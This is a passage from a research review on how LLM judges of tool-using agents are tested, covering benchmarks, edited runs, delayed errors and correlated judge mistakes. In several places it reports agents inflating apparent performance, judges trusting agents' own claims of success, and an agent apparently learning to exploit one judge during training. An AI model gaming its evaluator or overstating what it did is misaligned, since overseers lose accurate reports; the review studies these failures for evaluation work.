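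The paper also gives a general result for cases where the evaluator's observations are a fixed function of the state. If the policy that looks best to the evaluator isn't truly optimal, compared with an optimal policy it must inflate its apparent performance, sacrifice real performance to make a better impression, or do both. For example, an agent sacrifices real performance when it fills the log with details the user doesn't want just to prove that an installation worked.

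Lang and colleagues note that if an ideal evaluator knew the agent's exact policy, its estimated returns would match the true returns on average. But training changes the policy. In the refund example, a score of 0.95 is right only while 5% of the orders have an earlier refund. If the agent learns to stop checking for earlier refunds and that share rises to 40%, the best estimate falls to 0.60. A judge that still gives 0.95 has a bias of 0.35, although neither the judge nor the information it receives has changed.

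### Delayed consequences

An edit to an action usually changes what the agent reads next. If a tester changes the order number in a lookup, the response should describe a different order, perhaps with a different price, and the refund amount and final reply may have to change too. The record can become inconsistent if the tester leaves those later steps alone, but if they change, a judge that reads the whole run is responding to many differences at once.

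Showing the judge only the run up to the edited action avoids this problem. But the tester still needs to know the action's value, which depends on what happens afterwards, and the damage can take a long time to appear. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, examined 1,184 failed runs by coding agents working at a command line. By step 7, half the runs had made the error that decided the outcome. By about step 12, half had passed the point after which the annotators saw no recovery, and by about step 16, half had shown a visible sign of failure.

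Wang and colleagues found a similar delay in 88 failed runs by teams of agents answering questions. The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between a fault and its symptom was 67% of the run. A language model labelled the runs, and the researchers did not have people check its labels. The step it chose was within one step of an earlier human label in 59% of the runs, so the exact percentages are less certain than the general pattern.

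A tester who plants a fault knows where it is, whereas the fault behind an ordinary failed run is hard to locate. When the automated system in *TrajAudit* (2026) picked the wrong step as the source of a coding agent's failure, 81% of its guesses were too late, with an average delay of 14.5 steps. But knowing where a fault is doesn't show how much damage it will do. If the tester stops the run at step 10, a fatal error at step 7 may still look harmless.

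Studies of failed runs leave out the errors that agents repaired in time to succeed. Failed runs can also contain errors that did not cause the failure. In 11 runs, Wang and colleagues identified a fault that came later than the step people had labelled as decisive. In most of these runs, the earlier step was a real error that the agents later repaired, and a different fault caused the failure.

*How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) measured recovery directly by corrupting models' outputs while they worked as agents. After a malformed tool call, the agents still completed the task correctly in 3.3% to 25.9% of cases, depending on the model. Some noticed that the change they wanted hadn't happened and tried again, while others checked their call against the tool's specification and corrected it. For the model that recovered most often, the average value after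 the fault is about 0.26 rather than 0. Malformed calls often produce an error message, so these rates probably don't apply to a silent fault such as Althoubi's misplaced edits.

Fan and colleagues handle delayed consequences by labelling every step that depends on an error as wrong until the agent corrects the error or moves to an unrelated subtask. This rule helps people label runs consistently, but it doesn't measure a step's value. If an agent looks up the wrong order and then reads the returns policy for that item, the second step counts as wrong even if it leaves the chance of success unchanged.

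#### Separating luck from the action's effect

The longer a run continues, the more its result can depend on chance. Suppose a tester compares two ways of looking up an order, and the payment service goes down during one run but not the other. The difference in the results then reflects the outage and is not evidence about which lookup is better.

*Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of an action from luck by writing the next state as s′ = f(s, a, u), where s is the current state, a is the action and u is environmental noise, meaning everything random that the agent didn't choose. A tester can compare two actions in independent branches, each with its own noise, or give both actions the same noise.

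In one of the team's test problems, an agent sees a number c and chooses a number a. The environment adds noise u to a, where u is normally distributed with mean zero and variance σ². The reward is σ² − (c − (a + u))². The best choice is a = c, which earns 0 on average, while a = c + 1 earns −1 on average. We can calculate how hard it is to detect this difference.

1. The reward is σ² − u² for the best choice and σ² − (1 + u)² for the worse one.
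2. If both choices get the same noise, the difference between their rewards is −1 − 2u, which has variance 4σ².
3. If they get independent noise, u and u′, the difference is u² − (1 + u′)², which has variance 4σ⁴ + 4σ².
4. Independent branches therefore need σ² + 1 times as many comparisons for the same precision. With σ = 5, that is 26 times as many.

Sharing the noise leaves the term −2u, because the same noise affects the two choices differently. Kim and colleagues call this an interaction and prove that shared noise makes training estimates less variable when luck is large enough relative to the interaction. They also trained agents to play the Chrome browser's dinosaur game, where obstacles appear at random. Agents trained with shared noise hit 3.3% of obstacles, compared with 7.3% for those trained with independent branches. The 7.3% figure had a standard deviation of 14 percentage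 points across fifteen training runs, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

For a tool-using agent, sharing the noise means giving both branches the same outages, network delays and actions by other users. Li's sandbox does this by generating them from a fixed seed. When 868 of its episodes ran twice in identical worlds, the two runs matched 96% of the time on whether the agent had duplicated an effect. So with these events fixed, the agents' own random choices rarely changed that result. A tester working with a live payment service can't fix these events.

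### Actions that are nearly as easy to match as text

Many of an agent's actions only read information, and these avoid most of the difficulties. If a tool's output depends only on the current state and the call's arguments, a call that doesn't change the state cannot change the output of any later call. *TVCACHE* (2026), a system that saves tool results for reuse during training, relies on this argument. The shop's agent would get the same two responses whether it read the returns policy before or after looking up the order. A tester can swap those two calls, or repeat one, without rewriting the other tool responses.

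Some writes are also easy to reorder. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), each tool comes with a declaration of what it reads and changes, and a program uses these declarations to decide which calls need a fixed order. Two calls need a fixed order if one uses the other's result or changes something the other reads or changes. For example, an agent can update a customer's phone number and close an unrelated ticket in either order. The system's safety rules also forbid repeating a non-idempotent write, so a program can catch the duplicate charge.

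These shortcuts depend on accurate declarations, and reads can have side effects. The IETF's draft internet standard *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025) defines a type of request that doesn't alter the resource it queries, but the server may still use memory and computing time to answer it, or create additional resources. Searches of sent mail in Li's sandbox lag by two minutes, so the same search can give a different result if the tester moves it earlier. Even when the tool responses are identical, an agent that reads them in a different order may choose a different next action.

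Within those limits, a tester can find out with little effort whether a judge penalises a redundant lookup or scores one harmless order of calls higher than another. The results may not show how the judge scores refunds, emails and deletions, where a mistaken approval can do far more damage.

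## What do benchmarks of agent judges measure, and what can they not isolate?

Most published evidence about agent judges comes from unedited runs. Researchers let agents attempt tasks, ask people to label the results, and count how often a judge agrees with the labels. These benchmarks measure how accurate a judge is on a particular collection of runs, but they are much less useful for finding out why it makes mistakes.

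### Verdicts on whole runs

AgentRewardBench, which Xing Han Lù and colleagues released in 2025, covers agents that use websites. Agents built on four language models produced its 1,302 trajectories while attempting tasks from five existing benchmarks. An expert reviewed each trajectory and recorded whether the agent had succeeded, caused side effects or repeated itself unnecessarily. Experts agreed with one another about success 89.3% of the time.

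The team tested 12 judges, mainly by their precision and recall. Precision is the share of runs passed by a judge that succeeded, and recall is the share of successful runs that the judge passed. Precision matters most to a developer who trains an agent on the passed runs, because the agent will imitate any failures among them. No judge reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the runs each one passed were failures.

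The rule-based programs that come with the web benchmarks had 83.8% precision but only 55.9% recall. For every 100 runs that experts considered successful, the programs reported about 67 successes (55.9/0.838), and 11 of those were wrong. A tester who uses a program like this to estimate an action's value may therefore underrate an action that leads to a good result the program doesn't recognise. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, found similar problems with rules for computer-use agents, which operate ordinary desktop and phone software. A judge based on the coding agent Codex disagreed with the rules on 71 of about 1,000 runs. A person who didn't know which verdict came from the judge agreed with it on 48 of those.

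Lù and colleagues also found that one important cause of judges' errors was accepting the agent's own account of what it had done. If an agent writes that it has submitted a form, the judge may pass the run without checking whether the form went through. The benchmark shows that this happens, but not how much the agent's statement raises the score. To measure that, a tester would have to remove the statement and leave the rest of the run unchanged.

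The judge in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) answers similar questions in a different order. It assesses side effects, repetition and efficiency before success, so that it checks for problems before reaching a verdict. This order seems sensible, but measuring its benefit would require judging the same runs with the questions in both orders.

#### What a side-effect flag is worth

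In one set of tests with GPT-4o mini as the judge, precision on side effects was only about 7%, so a reviewer would have to open about 14 flagged runs to find one real case. If a developer deducted reward for each flag, about 93% of the penalties would fall on runs without side effects.

But 7% precision doesn't show that a judge can't recognise side effects, because precision also depends on how common they are. Here are two invented judges, each tested on a different set of 1,000 runs:

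| | Judge that flags half of all runs at random | Judge that catches every side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a side effect | 70 | 10 |
| Of these, flagged | 35 | 10 |
| Harmless runs flagged | 465 | 133 |
| Precision | 7% | 7% |
| Flag rate with a side effect, minus flag rate without | 0 points | 87 points |

The second judge is far better, and its precision is low only because side effects are rare in the runs it judges. Paired discrimination doesn't have this problem, because the tester decides how many runs contain a fault.

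#### How newer judges do

Those results are for models available in 2025, and newer judges do better. *OpenWebRL* (2026), Wan and colleagues and *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) report these figures for success on AgentRewardBench:

| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| WebJudge, using GPT-4o | 73.7% | 71.2% |
| WebJudge, using o4-mini | 82.0% | 47.8% |
| SeekJudge-9B, a small model trained for the task | 74.2% | 79.2% |
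| Prompted GPT-5.6, Claude Opus and Claude Haiku | 77–89% | 35–65% |
| Kev-4B, a small decision model | 65.3% | 88.0% |

The newest prompted models are about as precise as the rule-based programs and, like them, miss many successful runs. Some of this precision comes from strictness, since a judge that passes only the clearest successes makes few false passes. Kev-4B returns a score, so raising the pass mark makes it stricter. When *To Jev or Not to Jev* raised the mark until Kev-4B matched the 81.8% precision of GPT-5.6 with reasoning, Kev-4B's recall fell from 88.0% to 29.3%.

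AUROC is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen successful run above a randomly chosen failed one, so it doesn't depend on the pass mark. Kev-4B's AUROC was 0.887 and Claude Opus's was 0.933. Opus was therefore better at telling successful runs from failed ones, but the gap is much smaller than the gap in precision.

### Labels for single steps

A verdict on a whole run doesn't show which actions the judge misread. For AgentProcessBench, Fan and colleagues had people label all 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs. The runs came from five models attempting the same 200 tasks, which covered answering questions from Wikipedia, researching on the web, calling software functions and handling customer service.

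Each step has one of three labels:

- **+1** if it is correct and moves the task forward, such as looking up the right order.
- **0** if it is reasonable but achieves little, such as opening a valid web address that returns an error.
- **−1** if it is wrong or harmful, such as misreading a tool's output, breaking a policy or repeating a failed action without changing anything.

Two experts labelled each trajectory independently and agreed on 89.1% of steps. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.767, which implies that they would have agreed on about 53% of steps by chance. The experts could see labels suggested by three language models, which might have influenced them. To check this, other annotators labelled 100 of the trajectories without the suggestions, and their labels matched the originals on 84% of steps. Two of the three models were also among the judges tested,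 but neither came first.

#### What the judges got wrong

The team tested 20 models as judges, all from early 2026 or before. The best, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning on, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly. The best open model scored 68.5%, and the weakest model 35.3%. Finding the first error was harder, and Gemini identified the right step, or correctly reported no error, in 65.8% of runs.

Based on the benchmark's statistics, a judge that approved every step would score roughly 60%, and about a third of the 20 models scored lower. On the function-calling tasks, such a judge would score about 77%. Gemini without reasoning scored 77.6% on those tasks, hardly better than approving every step, and it gave the right answer about the first error in only 40.8% of those runs.

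Fan and colleagues examined the mistakes of two judges in detail. Both gave +1 too often and had the most trouble with neutral steps, which they frequently labelled as correct. The team argues that this happens because the usefulness of a neutral step often becomes clear only later. For example, a search looks productive when the agent makes it, but it contributes nothing if the agent never uses the results.

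The judges' lean towards +1 could come from a real bias or from missing errors that they would otherwise mark down. The benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations, and only bias has a simple remedy, which is to make the judge stricter.

#### Settling delayed consequences by convention

Under the benchmark's inheritance rule, steps that depend on an uncorrected error also count as errors. Suppose an agent looks up the wrong order at step 3 of a ten-step run, never notices, and handles the wrong order competently from then on. Steps 3 to 10 all get −1. Here is how three judges would score:

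| What the judge does | Labels matched |
|---|---|
| Finds the error at step 3 and marks everything after it as wrong | 10 of 10 |
| Notices the problem only at step 5 and marks everything after it as wrong | 8 of 10 |
| Finds the error at step 3 but judges each later step on its own merits | 3 of 10 |

The judge that notices the error late scores much higher than the one that locates it exactly but doesn't apply the rule. First-error accuracy is useful because it gives the latter full credit.

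The rule takes the place of an experiment, since nobody reran the task from step 4 to see how likely the agent was to recover. The judges are also instructed in their prompt to assess each step on the information available at the time, so facts hidden from the agent shouldn't count against a step.

Fan and colleagues tested whether the inheritance rule is useful in practice by having judges choose the best of eight attempts at web research tasks, with and without the rule. Dropping it reduced the success rate of the chosen attempts from 64.2% to 50.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning and from 58.5% to 52.8% for Gemini, but raised it from 49.1% to 52.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning. The percentages are consistent with a set of 53 tasks, in which case the change would be three tasks for Gemini and two for DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning. The rule may well help judges that can follow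 a chain of errors, but these results are weak evidence for that.

### Other ways of labelling steps

Four other benchmarks test judgments of single steps. *Agent-RewardBench* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which is unrelated to the similarly named AgentRewardBench, had judges choose the better of two responses to the same situation, in settings that ranged from websites to driving and Minecraft. Ten models wrote the responses, and three graduate students removed pairs in which the wrong answer was marked as better. The best judge, a 2024 Gemini model, chose correctly 61.6% of the time. In the safety category, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose correctly 22.4% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

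A score that far below chance suggests the judge systematically preferred the unsafe response. However, the team had kept only pairs that were moderately or very difficult for small models. This filter could favour pairs that mislead judges in general, so a judge would probably prefer unsafe actions less often in ordinary use than the 22.4% score suggests.

*Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae et al., 2025) introduces WebRewardBench, which gives the judge five possible next actions on a website, one from a human expert and four from models. An action can differ from the expert's and still be valid. For example, an agent may click a search box before typing, or fill it in directly, so the team used rules and their own checks to remove such cases.

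The benchmark's main weakness is the reasoning attached to each action. The human experts didn't record their thoughts, so a language model wrote an explanation for each expert action afterwards. The correct option may therefore have a recognisable style. Web-Shepherd, the team's own process reward model, was trained on data with explanations added in the same way. Its larger version ranked the expert's action first in 80% to 96% of steps, compared with 47% to 54% for GPT-4o. Style could explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it, because a GPT-4o-mini agent also completed tasks 10.9 percentage points more often when Web-Shepherd checked its actions than when GPT-4o-mini did.

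The other two benchmarks cover computer-use agents. *CUARewardBench* (2025) labels an action as correct if it raises the probability that the run will succeed, and incorrect if it lowers it. This is close to the progress measure that Setlur and colleagues use for mathematics, but here annotators estimated the direction of the change by inspection. They chose good actions that helped a lot without being obvious, and bad actions that did serious damage while looking reasonable. They largely left out redundant actions, which were hard to identify reliably. But to find out whether a judge penalises harmless steps, a tester needs redundant actions that leave the probability of success unchanged.

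The benchmark also contains a clear case of hidden state. An agent compressed an image to under 600 KB, as its task required, but the judge saw only screenshots, and none showed the file's size.

Later results on the same actions show how much a judge's prompt matters. Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, report GPT-5's scores with two prompts. GPT-5 caught 61.6% of bad actions and accepted 92.3% of good ones when the prompt showed the run only up to the current step. When the prompt showed the whole run and also asked about redundant steps and the first error, GPT-5 caught 86.0% of bad actions but accepted only 64.8% of good ones. The prompts differ in both what they show and what they ask, so we can't tell from these scores which difference made the judge stricter.

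Wan and colleagues built CUAStepBench, a benchmark with a label for every step. About 500 of its 5,634 steps are errors, so a judge that approved everything would be right about 91% of the time. They therefore report how well judges find the errors. Their best system caught 43.0% of the errors, and 48.7% of the steps it flagged were wrong.

The team kept only runs on which an earlier version of its own judge was unsure whether the agent had succeeded, to keep the benchmark difficult. This removes runs the judge got confidently wrong, where a strong bias would be most likely to show.

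| Benchmark | What the judge assesses | Who supplied or checked the labels | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRewardBench | Whole web runs | Experts | 1,302 runs |
| AgentProcessBench | Every step of a tool-using run | Two experts per run | 1,000 runs, 8,509 steps |
| Agent-RewardBench | Two responses to the same situation | Three graduate students checked the pairs | 1,136 pairs |
| WebRewardBench | Five possible next web actions | Human experts supplied the correct action; the researchers checked the others | 776 steps |
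| CUARewardBench | Whole computer-use runs and selected actions | Human annotators | 272 runs, 346 actions |
| CUAStepBench | Whole computer-use runs and every step | One annotator, with two reviewing doubtful labels | 278 runs, 5,634 steps |

### Why agreement with people can't isolate a bias

The length of an agent's run varies with its correctness, as does the length of the mathematical solutions in *ProcessBench*. Run length also varies with the task and the agent, so a long run and a short one rarely differ only in length.

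In AgentProcessBench, run length is related to success, but the direction depends on the task. On the web research tasks, failed runs averaged 7.8 agent steps and successful ones 4.0, since agents that were stuck kept searching. On the function-calling tasks, failed runs were shorter, at 9.6 steps against 11.5, because a round ends as soon as the agent stops calling tools. A judge biased toward short runs would therefore gain accuracy on the research tasks and lose it on the function-calling tasks. The choice of agent also affects the statistics. The smallest of the five models succeeded least often but had a relatively high share of correct steps, because it gave up early on difficult tasks and had fewer chances to make mistakes.

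The following invented counts are for a judge that ignores length completely. It passes 90% of successful runs and 20% of failed ones.

| Runs | Number | Passed by the judge | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, successful | 40 | 36 | 90% |
| Short, failed | 60 | 12 | 20% |
| **All short runs** | **100** | **48** | **48%** |
| Long, successful | 80 | 72 | 90% |
| Long, failed | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| **All long runs** | **100** | **76** | **76%** |

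The judge passes long runs 28 percentage points more often, but only because long runs succeed more often in this collection. Conversely, if long runs failed more often, a judge biased toward length could pass long and short runs at the same rate.

In this example, an analyst with reliable labels can solve the problem by comparing successful runs only with each other, and failed runs only with each other. In practice that's often not enough, because some failures are more obvious than others. Suppose the short failures come from weak agents that never open the right page, while the long ones come from strong agents that get a single date wrong. The judge will pass more of the long failures because their mistakes are harder to see, so it will still look biased towards length.

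The analyst could also match runs by agent and by task. The task source clearly matters. In *OpenWebRL*, the precision of WebJudge with GPT-4o ranged from 66.7% on one source to 92.3% on another. But five task sources, four agents and two outcomes already divide the 1,302 runs of AgentRewardBench into 40 groups averaging about 33 runs, and splitting each group into short and long runs leaves about 16. Statistical methods can combine the groups, but they can adjust only for recorded differences.

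Changing one thing while keeping the run the same is more reliable. Wan and colleagues did this with 123 runs from CUAStepBench in which a single screenshot was enough to determine the outcome. They always showed the judge that screenshot and added either other screenshots from the same run or meaningless images that took up the same amount of input. With more real screenshots, precision fell from 56% to 45% while recall rose slightly. The meaningless images caused no such decline in overall performance.

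The judge became more lenient when it saw more of the run. The runs and their labels stayed the same, so differences in task or agent can't explain the change. The extra content was responsible, since adding the same amount of meaningless input didn't have this effect. The benchmark's ordinary accuracy figures could not have shown this. The judge used a small open model, so a stronger one might be less affected.

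Benchmark scores can also fail to predict what happens when an agent trains against a judge. Wan and colleagues used several judges to reward the same agent and tracked how often the judge and the rule-based programs passed its runs. With CUAJudge, the judge's pass rate rose by 30.1 percentage points during training, while the programs' rose by only 5.1. With OS-Themis, the two rose by 7.9 and 5.0 points. Yet CUAJudge scored higher on CUAStepBench when both judges used the same underlying model, with an F1 (which combines precision and recall) of 66.7 against 59.8. The programs also make mistakes, but those mistakes would have to differ greatly between the two training runs to explain why the gap was so much larger with CUAJudge. More likely, the agent learned to do something that CUAJudge rewarded and the programs didn't.

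### What unedited runs are good for

Benchmarks of unedited runs show which mistakes agents make and where in a run they make them. In AgentProcessBench's customer-service tasks, the first error tends to come late, often when the agent breaks a policy or misunderstands a new request. In its question-answering and web research tasks, the first error often comes at the first step, frequently because of a badly formed tool call. A tester who plants only badly formed calls in customer-service runs would learn little about how a judge handles the usual problems there. The same concern applies to benchmarks that pair correct actions with wrong alternatives, such as ToolPRMBench, because their faults may not resemble natural ones.

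The labels also record what people consider a fault. Annotators for CUARewardBench didn't treat an extra click on the desktop as a harmful side effect, but they did count a change that somebody would have to undo. A tester needs a standard like this before deciding that an edit preserves an action's value.

Wan and colleagues asked an independent expert to judge all 278 CUAStepBench runs from the same instructions, screenshots and actions that the judges received, and the expert matched the final verdict on 80.9% of them. Because people disagree this often about the original runs, a tester should be cautious about using one as a clean parent. A better choice is a successful run in which independent annotators approved every step, because a fault planted there is less likely to be confused with one the agent had already made.

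## What goes wrong when actions are edited on paper and never run?

The easiest way to plant a fault in a clean run is to edit the saved record. In the broken-lamp case, the tester could change only the order number in the lookup, from 4127 to 4172, and ask a judge which version is better. The judge should prefer the original. Nobody has to simulate a shop or label the result, and a short program can make thousands of such pairs. Bhardwaj similarly argues that four of six types of agent test can use stored records at no extra token cost.

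Because the edited action was never run, the tester is assuming that it would have made the run worse, and the judge is reading a record that no real run would have produced.

### Nine ways to damage a record

KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, builds a whole test suite on this assumption. The method takes a good answer, damages it, and counts the original as the right choice. For agents, KC proposes nine kinds of damage:

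| What the edit alters | Edits |
|---|---|
| A tool call | Corrupt an argument, by reversing a word or changing a number; remove a required argument; add a nonsense argument; swap the tool for another one from the same run |
| A tool's response | Change the text that the tool returned |
| The sequence of steps | Insert a call to a made-up tool; remove a step before the last one; cut the run off halfway; add repeated steps at the end |

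KC's main measure, tool accuracy, is how often the judge prefers the original run. The judge sees each pair in both orders, so always choosing the first option doesn't raise its score. Trajectory-length bias is how often the judge prefers the longer run when the tester has added repeated steps.

The length measure is hard to interpret because a judge that recognises pointless repetition scores zero, but so does one that always picks the shorter run. A judge that guesses scores 50%. If the repeated step is a refund, a judge may prefer the longer run because it missed a double payment, not because it favours long runs. The cut-off edit offers a partial check, because there the original is the longer run and a judge that always picks the shorter one will get it wrong.

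KC has designed the agent tests but so far reports judge results only for text. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, compared original and damaged answers in four languages. Leaving out ties, it chose the original 81.5% of the time in English and 66.0% in Swahili. It preferred the padded answer in 7.5% of English comparisons (about 3 of 40) and 25% of Hindi ones (about 10 of 40). The agent tasks are handmade demonstrations, and KC says larger benchmarks would need more careful checks that the original runs are correct.

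### When the damaged run is no worse

Some of the nine edits can leave a run as good as before, or improve it. In an example from *AGORA* (2026), a method for shortening the history that an agent rereads, the agent should put a metal block in a cold bath. Deleting the step where the agent picked up the block made it inspect the block instead. Deleting a step where it looked at a thermometer didn't change its next action. A test that removes steps at random counts both deletions as damage. If the return subtracts any penalty for each call, a judge that prefers the run without the thermometer check is probably right, but the test would mark it wrong.

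Edits to a call have the same problem. Asking a search tool for 11 results instead of 10 is usually harmless, and a replacement tool may do the same job. One tool may ignore a nonsense argument while another rejects the whole call.

Changing a tool's response introduces an error that the agent didn't make. Suppose a weather tool returned 15°C for Paris, the agent gave that as its final answer, and the tester then changed the tool's response to 51°C. The call is still correct, but the answer now contradicts the response. A judge that scores individual steps should therefore lower its score for the answer but not for the call.

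### The old result gives the edit away

After the tester changes the order number in the lookup from 4127 to 4172, the recorded result still describes order 4127. A judge can catch this by comparing the two numbers, without knowing anything about refunds. If a real agent looked up the wrong order, the lookup would return the details of order 4172, perhaps a teapot, and the numbers would match. To catch that mistake, the judge would have to notice that the customer had complained about a lamp. A high score on the edited record is therefore weak evidence that the judge would catch the real mistake.

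The old result can also make the fault look harmless. In the edited record, the agent still refunds the right customer for the lamp, so a judge could reasonably conclude that the wrong number made no difference. In a real run, the careful agent would see the teapot and search again, while the hasty one might refund it. *SSCBench* (2026), which examines tests of agents rather than judges, notes that later tool calls may contradict a planted error in time, contradict it only after it has affected the run, or never expose it.

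One remedy is to rerun the rest of the task after the change, as *CausalFlow* (2026) does when it looks for repairs to failed runs. A tester can also make the change before the tool runs. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), a program intercepts an agent's first call, changes an argument (for example, from London to Manchester), and gives the agent the tool's real response to the altered call. Replaying the edited calls in a simulator, as Mohammadi does, also produces tool responses that match the edits, although some of the final replies in that work still state the old refund amount.

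Another option is to have a language model rewrite the record so that it is consistent. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, used one model to plan the changes and another to make them, taking account of earlier edits. When the aim was to make an agent break a rule, human reviewers had to correct 14 of the 16 transcripts. The team attributes this mainly to the editing model's safety training, because the tasks involved harmful requests. The rate may therefore be lower for ordinary faults. Even a fluent rewrite contains the model's guess about what the tool would have returned.

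#### Do judges use the mismatch?

Judges don't score very well on these tests, so mismatches don't make them trivial. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) used a language model to plant faults in the runs of research agents, which search for information and write reports. The model edited one step and left the surrounding steps and tool responses unchanged. Two annotators checked every pair of original and edited runs. The judges scored each version separately and succeeded only if they gave the original a higher score.

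On 132 pairs with tool-use faults, the best judge, GPT-5.3-Codex, succeeded 54.5% of the time. Ties counted as failures, so a judge that never noticed the edits would score close to zero rather than 50%. GPT-5.4 caught 10 of the 11 cases where the agent used the wrong tool. But on the 67 pairs where the edit dropped a constraint, corrupted an argument or made a response irrelevant, no judge exceeded 59.7%.

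Judges often overlook an edit even when the old record could reveal it. The scores don't show how judges caught the other edits. To find out, a tester could show the judge the same edited call twice, once with the old response and once with the record ending at the call. If the judge catches the fault much more often with the old response, it is relying on the mismatch between that response and the edited call.

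### Pairs that end at the disputed action

*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) avoids the mismatch by ending the record just before the disputed action. Each of its 984 cases contains the history, a correct next action, a wrong one, and a description of the available tools. The judge chooses between the two actions, so guessing scores 50%. The tasks come from four existing benchmarks that supply a reference solution or a list of milestones.

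The team collects wrong actions in two ways. In one, offline sampling, a model reads the reference solution up to some step and proposes the next action. If the proposal differs from the reference in its tool or its main arguments, it becomes the wrong action in a pair without being executed.

In online sampling, a model attempts the whole task and the team keeps the failed runs. Another model uses the reference to find the first wrong step and propose a correction. The wrong action was run, but the procedure doesn't include running the correction to see whether the task would then have succeeded.

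Both methods can produce bad labels, so three models (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) vote on whether the supposedly correct action is strictly better. The team keeps a pair if all three vote yes and discards it if all three vote no. People check some of the pairs on which the models disagree. In a random sample of 100 cases the models had voted on, their verdicts matched human judgment 96% of the time.

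These are the results for some of the 17 judges, as percentages of correct choices:

| Judge | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolPRM-GRPO, trained on similar pairs | 84.7 | 73.3 | 86.4 | 70.0 | 78.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.5 | 93.0 | 45.9 | 70.0 | 75.1 |
| GPT-5 | 87.3 | 82.5 | 44.1 | 83.7 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.6 | 80.1 | 35.2 | 62.1 | 63.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 65.3 | 70.1 | 43.2 | 36.0 | 53.6 |
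| Math-Shepherd, a process reward model for mathematics | 59.3 | 33.6 | 53.0 | 57.7 | 50.9 |

Six of the seven open general-purpose models averaged below 55%, as did all four process reward models built for mathematics or web browsing. So skill at scoring written steps seems to carry over poorly to tool calls. The highest-scoring model has only 4 billion parameters, but its training used reinforcement learning on other pairs from BFCL and ToolSandbox.

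#### The reference path is not the only right path

If the reference solution finds the lamp order by its number, offline sampling may label a search by surname as wrong, even though the careful agent does equally well with either. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and the vote should remove many such pairs. If one pair in ten still contained two equally good actions, a perfect judge would have to guess on those pairs and would average 95% accuracy overall.

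The same mistake can reverse a comparison between agents. *GUI-Libra* (2026) describes a situation with a demonstrated action, an equally valid alternative and an invalid action. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one agent takes the demonstrated action 60% of the time and the valid alternative 40%, while another takes the demonstrated action 70% of the time and the invalid one 30%. Matching against the demonstration favours the second agent, although only the first always acts correctly. *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools* (2026) similarly replaced a check for the expected tool calls because it penalised capable models that worked out a step without calling a tool.

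#### Voting can hide a shared blind spot

The vote can also hide errors that all three models share. If they all judge a wrong action to be right, they will reject the pair, and the team will discard it as mislabelled. If this happens to 10 pairs out of 100, and the models judge the other 90 correctly, each will score 100% on the finished benchmark, even though its accuracy on the original 100 pairs was 90%.

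Models often share mistakes like this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern in judges that compare pairs of text answers. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time on one dataset, but their errors had an average correlation ρ of 0.56. The team estimates how many independent judges would provide as much information as n correlated ones:

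n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

Three votes from three companies were worth about 1.4 independent votes. The correlation may be different for tool calls, but there is little reason to assume it disappears. The 96% agreement with people is a check of the labels, so it doesn't show how many valid pairs the filter threw away. Having people review a sample of the unanimous rejections would give an estimate of that number.

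The BFCL results complicate this argument. If the filter kept only pairs that the voters understood, GPT-5 and Claude should do well on them, but both scored below 50%. The paper doesn't explain why. One possibility is that the vote revealed which action the team considered correct, by asking whether that action was better, while the test hides this.

Unusual tool rules could also be responsible. In one BFCL case, an agent has to copy files to another folder. The wrong action gives the copy command full file paths, which would work on most computers. But this tool accepts only files in the current folder, so the agent has to change folder first. A judge that relies on general knowledge of copy commands would choose wrongly, while one trained on similar pairs could learn the rule. Running both actions would show which one works.

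### Why testers use them anyway

Pairs made on paper take little effort, and they can cover tools that would be slow or dangerous to run. They also work well enough for testing whether a judge catches obvious faults. A call that leaves out a required argument is wrong whatever is in the shop's database, and the tester can confirm this from the tool's description. A judge that prefers such a call to a correct one has a serious problem.

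There is also some evidence that the scores predict how much a judge helps in practice. Li and colleagues used different judges to choose among eight candidates during tasks from GTA and BFCL. Judges with higher benchmark scores improved the agents' results more, and those scoring below 50% often made the results worse. This suggests that the labels are not mostly noise.

Editing an action without running it is much less suitable for faults that depend on what a tool would have returned. A missing argument is a fair test if the record ends at the call, but to learn how a wrong order number affects a run, someone has to run the lookup with that number.

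## What does replaying an edited run against its clean parent reveal?

Mohammadi's simulated support desk replays each edited run, so the record contains no tool results from before the edit that would reveal it. One judge tested on it flagged more than half of a set of 200 faulty runs, even though it had no way to distinguish them from correct ones.

### A support desk with known faults

The simulated agent handles refund requests with seven tools. Three look up the customer, the order and the refund policy. The others check eligibility, issue a refund, escalate the case and send a reply.

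There are six kinds of case. In two, the shop owes the customer either the full price or the price minus a restocking fee of 5% to 15%. In the other four, the agent should escalate because the return window has expired, the item is non-refundable, the order belongs to someone else, or the shop has already refunded it.

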